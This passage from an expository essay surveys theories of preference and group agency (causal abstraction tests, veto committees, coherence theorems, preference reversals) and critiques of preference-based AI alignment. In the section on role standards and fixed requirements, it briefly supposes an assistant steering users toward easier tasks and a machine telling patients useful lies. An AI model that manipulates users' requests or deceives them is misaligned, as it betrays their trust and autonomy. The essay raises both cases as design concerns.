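List and Pettit later counted a group as an agent if it has something that works as beliefs and something that works as motives, and can process both. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a purely behavioural test instead. They ask whether treating the group as one goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if circumstances changed.

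The test compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member and a rule for how each one decides. The simpler model replaces the members with a single decision-maker. One can work out the effect of a change by making it in the detailed model and summarising the result, or by translating the change into the simpler model and making it there. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simpler model an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods always give the same answer. Ku's consistency test for brains has a similar form. The group is one agent if the decision-maker in the simpler model always chooses what is best by some utility function.

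The main example is a common two-part design for learning programs. The critic learns to predict the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.6, and otherwise they lead to state 0. The probability of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. An accurate critic rates A at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and B at 0.62, so the actor chooses B. If we swap the two reward probabilities, the ratings become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor chooses A. In both cases, a single agent that wanted the reward would have chosen the same action as the actor. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities if the critic predicts perfectly, so the pair is one agent with a goal that neither part has.

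This solves a puzzle about the design. The actor and critic together act to influence the state because the reward depends on it, yet when researchers analyse them separately, a standard method implies that neither has an incentive to do so.

### Trivial agents and shared goals

If a utility function may give every outcome the same value, anything counts as an agent, because every action is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require an agent to be non-trivial, meaning that it follows different rules in at least two sets of circumstances. This requirement excludes a rock but includes the actor and critic, because changing the rewards changes the action.

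A group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule whatever the circumstances. The proof of this assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information to which the group's decision directly responds, and that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make people one agent either. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet. Meeting at the station is worth 1 to each, meeting in the park is worth 2 to each, and missing each other is worth 0. If each makes the best response to the other's choice, they may settle on the station, because neither gains by going to the park alone. A single agent controlling both would always choose the park, so the simpler model predicts wrongly and they fail the test, although their utility functions are identical. They would pass if each chose on the assumption that the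 other would adapt to that choice.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a voting country resembles an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q, and Q is the total for the world. A citizen's utility is:

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers then lowered a by random amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute.

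In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues tested its predictions on 500 new examples against a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels. They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility, and payments give citizens a reason to be honest. The second rule adopts the median vote, and the third adopts the wishes of a randomly chosen citizen.

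| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was almost certain in advance, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the form that the simpler model assumes. The median vote result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that a single utility function would predict the vote well. Under the random dictator rule, a perfectly rational person makes every decision, but a different person may decide each time, so no fixed goal describes the country. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Their citizens have unusually tidy preferences, and a real electorate might fit the model much less well.

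A group can pass the causal test even if its goal is bad for every member. In the same kind of model, suppose five identical countries each have a utility of 12q − q² − Q². If each makes its best response to the others, they all choose q = 1, and Q is 5. These choices also maximise a single function, the sum of 12q − q² across the five countries, minus Q². The world therefore behaves exactly like one agent that counts the shared harm once instead of five times. This remains true if a tax changes the 12 in any of the countries.

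Each country gets a utility of 12 − 1 − 25 = −14, although each would get 0 if nobody polluted. The function that describes the world's behaviour ranks these outcomes in the opposite order, assigning 55 − 25 = 30 to the outcome with pollution and 0 to the one without it. The test can therefore identify a goal that predicts a group's behaviour well but gives no guidance to someone who wants to help its members.

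### When members gain by combining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when agents benefit from forming a larger agent. They are mainly interested in the parts of a neural network, but the mathematics applies to any agents that fit their definition. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes the agent favours. The value of outcome o to agent i is the logarithm of its probability, log Pᵢ(o).

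A group's distribution is a weighted geometric average of its members' distributions:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because values are logarithms, this amounts to making the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A member gains from joining if her average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under her own.

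With only two outcomes, two different agents can never both gain. Suppose Ann gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4, while Bob gives tea 0.8 and coffee 0.2. If x is the group's probability for tea and xᵢ is a member's, that member's gain is:

(x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

With equal weights, x is about 0.71. Ann gains 0.11 × 0.41 = 0.045, because tea is her favourite and she now gets it more often. Bob loses about 0.125, because he gets tea less often. Changing the weights doesn't help, since x always lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If Ann preferred coffee and Bob preferred tea, both would lose.

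A third outcome can change this. Suppose Ann and Bob both like dinner best, but she has some liking for a concert and he has some liking for football:

| | Dinner | Concert | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Bob | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Together, equal weights | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each member's minor interest almost disappears because the other gives it so little probability. Dinner becomes more likely, and both gain about 0.13.

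These gains are measured against an unusual baseline, in which Ann on her own goes to the concert a tenth of the time even though she likes dinner more. Joining Bob helps her by making her behaviour less random, so she would gain nothing if she always chose her favourite outcome. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing parts of a mind or a network, which may well behave randomly, than for predicting when rational people will form a group.

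Lee and colleagues also prove several limits on composition. An ordinary weighted average of the distributions, which works like a random dictator, can never help one member without harming another. For some sets of agents, no positive weights make all of them better off. An agent made of smaller agents may gain from joining a group even though one of its parts loses. For example, a country could benefit from an alliance by this measure while one of its regions does not.

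### Committees with vetoes

Geometric averaging gives every member with a positive weight a kind of veto, because the group assigns zero probability to any outcome that she assigns zero. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth based an account of agency on vetoes in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*. He argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee in which each member has a utility function and any member can block a change.

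The two utility functions in the example of the pyramids and the panda could belong to the two members of such a committee. The committee would agree to save the statue, but one member would veto any change from losing the pyramids to losing the panda, and the other would veto the reverse. The outcome therefore depends on where the committee starts. Nobody can use it as a money pump, because it never accepts a series of trades that leaves any member worse off. When List and Pettit's court requires unanimity, its judgments are likewise consistent but incomplete.

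Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in the 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?*, that the committee's members would trade these gaps away. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, each with a probability of one half:

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Offer 2 | −1 | +3 |

If both members keep their vetoes, the committee refuses either offer. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The committee then behaves as though it had one utility function, the sum of its members' utilities, and both gaps disappear.

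The argument works only if the members can bind themselves, because once offer 1 arrives, the second member would prefer to use her veto. They must also foresee the choices they will face, or at least agree on a general rule for them. If one member always loses exactly as much as the other gains, such an agreement benefits neither. Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives members who can make binding agreements a reason to become a single agent with complete preferences. It doesn't show that they had those preferences before they agreed, and they could often reach any of several agreements, each filling the gaps in their preferences differently.

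### Kulveit's case for a theory of agents made of agents

All these accounts work upwards from the members to the group. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thinks a theory must also describe how a group acts on its members. He told Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that game theory describes relations between agents on the same level fairly well, whether they are people, companies or countries. He knows of no theory that describes relations between a company and its employees as well.

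His main example is a cult whose members approve of what they are doing and whose utility functions closely fit the cult's goals. The arrangement still seems wrong because the cult has gained agency at its members' expense. In a healthy family, by contrast, membership gives people more power to pursue their own aims.

Cults are a hard case for most theories of a group's preference. Suppose a recruit valued her family above the cult before she joined and now values the cult more. A weighted sum of the members' present utilities would favour the cult's plans, and so would the Pareto condition. The cult would also do well on the causal test, since members who all serve one goal are easy to model as one decision-maker. A theory has to represent the cult's influence on what its members want in order to identify the problem.

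Kulveit finds the existing tools inadequate for modeling groups as agents. Social choice theory combines agents' preferences, but the result is usually something like a contract rather than another agent of the same kind. The theory also cannot easily express a company's wish for its employees to be more loyal. Market models include effects in both directions, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. But a model limited to buying and selling leaves out the advice and private deals between people in a company. In a pure market, members who are less able to calculate may also lose all their influence.

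He wants a theory that applies at every scale, so that a person could be an agent made of conflicting desires and also part of a firm, which might itself be part of something larger. He accepts that nobody has developed such a theory yet and calls his group's attempt a moonshot. For now the proposal is a list of requirements. The cult example is a good reason for them, because it shows that a group can match its members' preferences perfectly by changing those preferences first.

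### Whether humanity is a group agent

List and Pettit's account sets the most demanding standard for humanity. It requires a group to have a procedure for reaching collective judgments and to keep its later judgments consistent with its earlier ones. Many governments and firms do this, at least roughly. The United Nations General Assembly is the nearest equivalent for the whole world, but only governments vote in it, and most of its resolutions don't bind them. Humanity has no body that can identify a conflict between two of its commitments and require everyone to follow the body's solution.

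Humanity comes closer to being a group agent on some single issues. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member state of the United Nations has ratified, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they have amended the treaty as scientists learned more. One could reasonably describe the parties to the treaty as a group agent with a goal, a way of gathering evidence and a way of revising its plans. But this agent's preferences cover very little beyond a small number of chemicals.

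The causal test is easier to pass because it requires no institutions. The five polluting countries pass it without meeting. Humanity might pass it for some kinds of behaviour, such as the use of a shared resource, and fail it for most others. Passing it would be weaker evidence of what humanity wants than satisfying List and Pettit's standard, since the goal that best predicts how people use a fishery could be one they all regret.

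According to Lee and colleagues, a group can benefit all its members only if their preferences are compatible. Most people strongly prefer human survival to extinction, so they have something in common, as Ann and Bob do with dinner. But this doesn't guarantee a combination that benefits everyone, and nobody can measure the probabilities needed for the calculation. Governments negotiating a treaty are more like Wentworth's committee. Each can refuse to join, so existing arrangements often continue even when few people like them. Governments could resolve some of their disagreements through trades, but no world authority can reliably make a powerful state keep its promise once doing so becomes a burden.

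Under Kulveit's requirements, an observer who found that humanity had a common goal would also need to know how people came to share it, because states, religions and markets all influence what people want.

Present humanity is therefore better described as many agents, some of them groups, that occasionally act as one on a single issue. Whether people's preferences would come to agree in future is a separate question. Agreement alone would not make them one agent, because people who all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it, as Ann and Bob could if they both wanted to meet in the park but ended up at the station.

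## The view that preference is the wrong thing to formalise

The theories so far all describe what people want in terms of comparisons between options. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the wrong starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They reject four claims that make up what they call the preferentist approach: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rationality consists in maximising expected utility, a machine that serves one person should satisfy her preferences, and a machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

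### Preferences without reasons

A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Suppose two travellers prefer trains to planes, one because she is afraid of flying and the other because planes pollute. If an airline introduces a clean electric plane, the second traveller may switch but the first won't. An assistant could not predict this difference from their past preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, to extend people's preferences to new options in ways they would endorse, a system needs information about their reasons.

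These reasons often involve thick evaluative concepts, such as health, honesty and humour, which both describe and evaluate. A defender of utility functions could treat honesty and health as features of an outcome and give each a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such concepts are more complicated than features. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with everything the field already knows. This shows that the features are hard to compute, but a utility function could still weigh them once they were computed.

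Their other, stronger reply is that giving each value a weight assumes a person can always trade one value against another. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. These options may be good in such different ways that neither is better, nor are they equally good. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling her decision in three steps. She evaluates each option by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The second step can leave the options unranked, whereas Armstrong's programme always produces a utility function.

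The usual evidence for gaps in a person's preferences is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, as with the statue at Giza. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which rationality conditions this evidence depends on. They add that the pattern arguably threatens rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete, because gaps would explain it without inconsistency.

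The data that companies use to train AI systems usually hides gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters must choose one of two answers and cannot say that they are unable to compare them. A rational rater who chooses arbitrarily in such cases will look as though she is making mistakes.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

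Many AI safety researchers have argued that advanced machines will have utility functions whether or not people do. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that an advanced machine would maximise expected utility, because it would avoid dominated strategies.

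The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorems exist. He examines the results that researchers cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem state which preferences can be represented by a utility function, but neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

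That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with debatable assumptions rather than theorems. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) offers one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the argument for completeness matters most. In an example adapted from Thornley, an agent owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar. It can swap both for a lost wedding album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. It prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. It might therefore make both swaps and lose a dollar for nothing.

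Thornley answers that the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

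*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and proposes another rule for choosing when preferences are incomplete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for series of choices, designed so that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

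The strongest reply is Wentworth and Lorell's argument that the members of a committee with vetoes would make trades that remove the gaps in its preferences. The main example in *Why Not Subagents* is a committee of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. So John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

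Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David could change mushroom to anchovy 40 times and anchovy to pepperoni 20 times. If John stops refusing 20 of the changes to anchovy and David stops refusing all 20 changes to pepperoni, they eat anchovy as often as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which leaves both better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some agreement of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Preferences without that pattern fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and assume that John and David expect the same offers.

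It also assumes that an agent with gaps refuses every trade it doesn't strictly prefer. An agent that followed Thornley's policy could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without ranking anchovy against the other two. In the discussion of Petersen's rule, Wentworth objected that an agent would choose a plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the same agent might choose differently if offered the same options again. Offered the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, it could take the album today and the egg with the dollar tomorrow. A strict preference between those two wouldn't allow this, and if they were tied, the agent would always have to choose the album over the egg alone, which it doesn't.

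Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument, since an agent can avoid foreseeable losses without a utility function. Wentworth's point still matters for a machine that makes a single plan for its entire period of operation, because its behaviour might never reveal the gaps in its preferences.

Gaps in preference also make risky choices harder. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the first box. The first box seems better, because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the second, plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' actual contents, so taking the second box also seems permissible. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the judgement that the first box is better. Anyone who gives up completeness needs a view on such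 cases, which expected utility theory settles automatically.

### Standards suited to a role

If a person's preferences have gaps and change over time, telling a machine to satisfy them may not determine what it should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it follow standards suited to its role instead. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should act as a good assistant would. They think companies already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which outcome they themselves prefer overall.

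On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. If she can't compare her options, it informs her and leaves the decision to her. It puts her values before her passing requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm other people for her.

Gaps in a machine's own preferences could reduce its incentive to influence what its user asks for. An assistant that added up its success across all tasks would benefit from persuading its user to ask for easier ones. If it ranked outcomes only within each task, leaving outcomes of different tasks uncompared, it would have no reason to prefer one task to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems.

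On this view, when a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it on fair terms. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, and adding up their preferences would favour allowing it. But copyright holders could reasonably reject it, so a fair standard might give them a veto.

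Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. They add that companies have more reason to follow rules that benefit everyone, including them, than to build a machine that serves all humanity impartially. If people can't agree, each can run a separate system as long as it does little harm to others. In other cases, a machine could follow rules that people would hypothetically agree to.

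### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose recording what people care about in thick models of value, which represent values together with the reasons for them and the links between them. A model might record that someone values honesty because it enables trust, and her health so that she can be there for her children. It could also include shared norms and social roles. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining which sentences people use. One approach they cite treats a value as a policy about what to pay attention to when choosing.

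They want such models to do three things:

- distinguish values from addictions, fads and the effects of pressure;
- represent collective values, such as trust within a community;
- apply values to new situations in a way that people can trace back to what they endorsed.

A ranking does none of these reliably. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under pressure, as Bernheim and Rangel exclude mistakes, but they have to decide what counts as pressure. Edelman and colleagues also criticise written lists of principles, such as the constitutions some companies give their chatbots, because plain text lacks the structure needed to reason reliably about values.

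The proposal covers institutions as well as machines. A social media user may want meaningful connection, but the platform measures engagement, its owners count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the user wanted. If the platform, the company and its regulators all used a model of what the user meant by connection, they would be less likely to mistake compulsive scrolling for connection. The same approach could help with political disagreements. A ranking shows only that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse. A thick model would also record that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity, so the two groups could look for a policy that respects both reasons.

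Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their method for separating values from other motives also relies on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value. Relying on that judgement is a normative assumption, like the ones needed to infer preferences from behaviour, and it could exclude the values of an unusual person or a small community.

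### Fixed requirements

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that AI should not simply follow combined preferences, but they also distrust negotiated standards, because people with harmful values could agree on harmful rules, which would then count as acceptable. They instead propose a fixed floor, which requires a machine to be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem while being factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Above that floor, it should adapt to different cultures and values. Advice about education, for example, could aim at earnings, independence or civic cohesion, depending on the user's goals.

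Kazeev and Phan make honesty one of the constraints that a machine may not trade for greater competence. A doctor's exaggerated confidence in a treatment may help a patient keep to it, so a machine that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. Under the honesty constraint, a machine may choose its emphasis carefully but may not invent facts, and it can refuse if no permitted answer exists. Kazeev and Phan would test accuracy with measures such as forecasting scores instead of asking users whether they liked the answer.

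They argue that the floor reflects what people want from AI when they think about it, even though people often reward flattery in practice. This argument brings back a form of idealised preference. They also accept that companies can enforce honesty only somewhat more strictly than the surrounding society does, because users would abandon a machine that lectured them about every sales pitch.

A machine could also pursue people's well-being directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but warn that this becomes paternalism if designers impose their own idea of a good life. To guard against this, they would let individuals and communities decide what a system should pursue. Preferences therefore regain an important role, though they now concern the system's goals as well as its individual actions.

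### The case for keeping preference

Standards can conflict, and settling a conflict requires some kind of ranking. If a user asks for a frank opinion that will hurt her, an assistant has to decide whether frankness or kindness matters more. Kazeev and Phan's own rule ranks every answer that meets the constraints above every answer that breaks one, then ranks the permitted answers by competence. If no benefit can justify even a tiny chance of breaking a constraint, this ranking violates continuity, so no single utility function fits it, but it is still a preference relation. This argument doesn't show that every standard needs a complete ranking, because a standard needs to rank only the options that the machine must choose between, and it can leave some choices to the user.

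Hypothetical agreement raises the same problem as idealised preference, because the answer depends on the conditions we imagine. Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 10 by cooperating. If they start from nothing and divide the 10 equally, each gets 5. If they start from what each could earn alone, which is 4 for Ann and nothing for Bob, and divide the extra 6 equally, Ann gets 7 and Bob gets 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention theories that require a fair starting position and others that require reasons nobody could reasonably reject, but they do not choose between them. Someone could also ask why an agreement she never made should bind her, much as Rosati asked why a person should follow her idealised self.

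Negotiators need preferences too, since each has to judge whether a proposed rule is better for her than no agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of this point. They would keep preferences as evidence of people's values, but they deny that satisfying preferences is the final goal.

### Formalism and ethics

Some of the objections concern only which mathematics to use. Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) is a recent attempt to do without it, using families of utility functions like the pair in the pyramids example. Incommensurable values are therefore a good reason to reject a single utility function, but they don't count against preference relations in general. The objection about missing reasons is also partly about the mathematics, since a richer model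 could store the reasons behind each preference and still produce a ranking from them.

The dispute about coherence theorems combines three questions. The first is the mathematical question of what the theorems state, and Thornley is right about that. The second is the normative question of whether a rational agent ought to have complete preferences, which Gustafsson addresses. The third is whether advanced machines will have complete preferences, which depends partly on how engineers build the machines.

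The ethical disagreement is about what to do with a preference once we have described it correctly, so people can accept the same formal model of someone and still disagree about how to help her. Suppose a thick model shows that a woman puts her career first because her family pressed her to, and that she now sincerely endorses this choice. A preferentist would help her pursue her career. Someone who thinks that pressure can make a preference illegitimate might first encourage her to reconsider. Kazeev and Phan's floor would allow either response.

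## Whether inconsistent people have a definite preference underneath

A description of a person's preference can be correct only if she has one. When her choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked, while Armstrong and Ku construct a utility function from the conflicting parts of her mind. Neither approach establishes whether she already had a definite preference that she expressed badly in her answers.

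### Signal and noise

In the online discussion of *the utility curve of the human population*, Nesov argued that inconsistent people can have a definite preference underneath. His critic had described a person's preferences as a diagram with arrows between possible situations, where some arrows are missing and others form loops. Any procedure that turns the diagram into a complete ranking must change it somewhere, and different procedures change different parts. The critic saw no reason to think any of them was the right one.

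Nesov replied that the arrows record a person's answers, not her preferences. As in his formal definitions, he treated a preference as a comparison of whole strategies for acting in the world, which are too large for anyone to comprehend. A question in English simplifies these strategies, and the person may also answer it wrongly. Nesov called such errors noise, which he said is not part of the signal. He pointed out that people recognise their own errors. Someone who sees that she answered wrongly doesn't want her answer to count as correct by definition.

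The critic responded that we can observe only whims, and that Nesov needed at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise. The critic asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov said he didn't know enough about market prices to judge the comparison, and that he was not proposing a method for finding the correct answers.

Nesov's point about recognised errors works well when a person has misread a menu, because she knows what she meant to order. It works less well for the car buyer whose preferences form a cycle, because he may agree that something is wrong without being able to say which comparison is the mistake.

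One way to repair inconsistent preferences is to change as few comparisons as possible, and *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* presents an algorithm based on this idea. In a single loop of three, removing any one comparison fixes the loop, so there is no unique smallest repair. But suppose a person has two loops, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A. Removing A ≻ B is the only single change that breaks both, so the smallest repair is unique, and the remaining comparisons rank B above A. But she may be surest of her preference for A over B, so the smallest repair need not be the correct one.

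### Alexander's denial of true preferences

The blogger Scott Alexander went further than Nesov's critic in *Secrets of the eliminati*, writing that he doesn't think there are true preferences. He thinks people have only separate tendencies, which different situations trigger, and that "preference" is a name for the pattern they form. For example, people run from burning buildings, which suggests that they strongly want to avoid death, but most never sign up for cryonics. Inferring that they secretly want cryonics, or that they don't mind death much and have little reason to run, assumes that a single attitude to death lies behind all of a person's decisions. Alexander would keep the word "preference" for tendencies that a person has brought into balance by reflecting on them.

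A commenter offered a simpler explanation of the same behaviour. People may want to live, to conform and to put things off. Only the wish to live matters in a fire, while all three affect the decision about cryonics. Another commenter compared preferences to a red pixel in a compressed image. The pixel is red even though no single bit in the file makes it red, and a preference could likewise be spread across the brain.

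These are good replies to the claim that preferences are unreal because we can't find them in one place, but they don't show that a person's preferences form a single ranking. If a person has such a ranking, it should show up however we ask about it, apart from errors, and psychologists have tested this.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to compare bets in two ways. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average.

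In their first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

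Lichtenstein and Slovic also wrote down what random noise would look like. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, makes a mistake in choosing with probability r, and independently makes a mistake in pricing with probability s. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of the four possible combinations of answers, as in the table below. Then:

a + d − b − c = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

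Dividing the second line by the first removes both error rates and leaves p(1 − p), which can never be more than 0.25.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Prices | Selling | Buying | Selling |
| Bets | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real |
| a: chose safe bet, priced it higher | 0.085 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| b: chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 0.425 | 0.271 | 0.321 |
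| c: chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| d: chose long shot, priced it higher | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.381 |
| Implied p(1 − p) | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.305 |

All three results are above 0.25, so no error rates make this model fit the observed shares exactly. The third is rough because it comes from only 14 people.

The model assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction, but Lichtenstein and Slovic think they are not, because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had almost no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but had no differential effect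 on prices.

Nesov could accept errors that lean in one direction, since a thermometer in the sun reads too high but the air still has a temperature. However, he would need to know which answer is closer to the truth. If people give too much weight to winnings when they set prices, they may also give too much weight to losses when they choose, and the experiment has no independent measure to check either answer against. Many psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences, meaning that they work out an answer when asked and the form of the question affects it. On the rival view, people discover preferences they already had.

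### Incentives and experience

Economists suspected that the students were careless because they had nothing to gain by answering well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment partly answers this objection. Students played the bets for money, and a roulette wheel generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, she sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise she played it. Under this rule, she did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to her. The students answered each question three times, and before the last time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still set prices that contradicted 56 per cent of their choices of the safe bet, but only 11 per cent of their choices of the long shot.

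In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested in experiments whether the effect would disappear under better controls. The reversals persisted and were, if anything, more common when they paid people according to their answers. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals.

*Preference Reversals* (2010) agrees that incentives changed the overall rate of reversals very little in these early studies. But it argues that the pattern of reversals also matters, and that when payments reward honest answers, this pattern is closer to what stable preferences with random errors would produce. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals partly to how people are asked to respond and partly to randomness in their choices.

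Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but act impulsively in unfamiliar situations. He proposed that with practice, feedback and something at stake, their behaviour comes to reflect what they want. A reversal in someone's first hour of pricing bets is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts that reversals will fade with experience.

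In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether reduced reversals by having people set prices in a market with several traders. This fits Plott's prediction, but a trader who sees what others pay may also copy them, which would make her prices more consistent without her learning anything about her own wishes. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this idea in repeated auctions and found signs that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen. When a market shows traders prices they could copy, fewer reversals are therefore weak evidence that the traders have discovered their own preferences.

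### How nearly choices fit a utility function

Reversal experiments use bets designed to produce conflicts, so they may exaggerate how inconsistent people are. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a broader test in 2014, with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. Only one account would pay out, with equal chances for each, and the cost of putting money into each account varied from decision to decision.

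The researchers scored consistency with an index, based on Afriat's work, that measures how far we must shrink a person's budgets before her choices stop contradicting each other. The shopper who bought apples and pears spent £10 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost £8. If we shrink each budget to £8, neither purchase reveals a strict preference, so her score is 0.8. A score of 1 means some utility function fits every choice. The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, and people whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

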